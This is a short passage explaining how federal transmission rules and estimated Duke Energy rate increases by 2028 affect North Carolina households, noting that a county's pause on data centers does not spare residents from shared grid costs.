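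Federal regulators had approved separate transmission rules in October for Duke Energy Carolinas, Duke Energy's other utility in the state. One of the regulators, David Rosner, called the rules' protections "meaningful, if imperfect" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

Duke estimates that a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $11.19 more by 2028 with Duke Energy Carolinas and $15.51 more with Duke Energy Progress. Those increases cover much more than data centers, and they apply whether or not the customer's county has a pause. A county can keep a data center's noise and water use away from its residents, but they still share the cost of the grid with customers in places that allow data centers. The commission's decisions on transmission and stranded power plants will affect their bills more than a local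 pause will.
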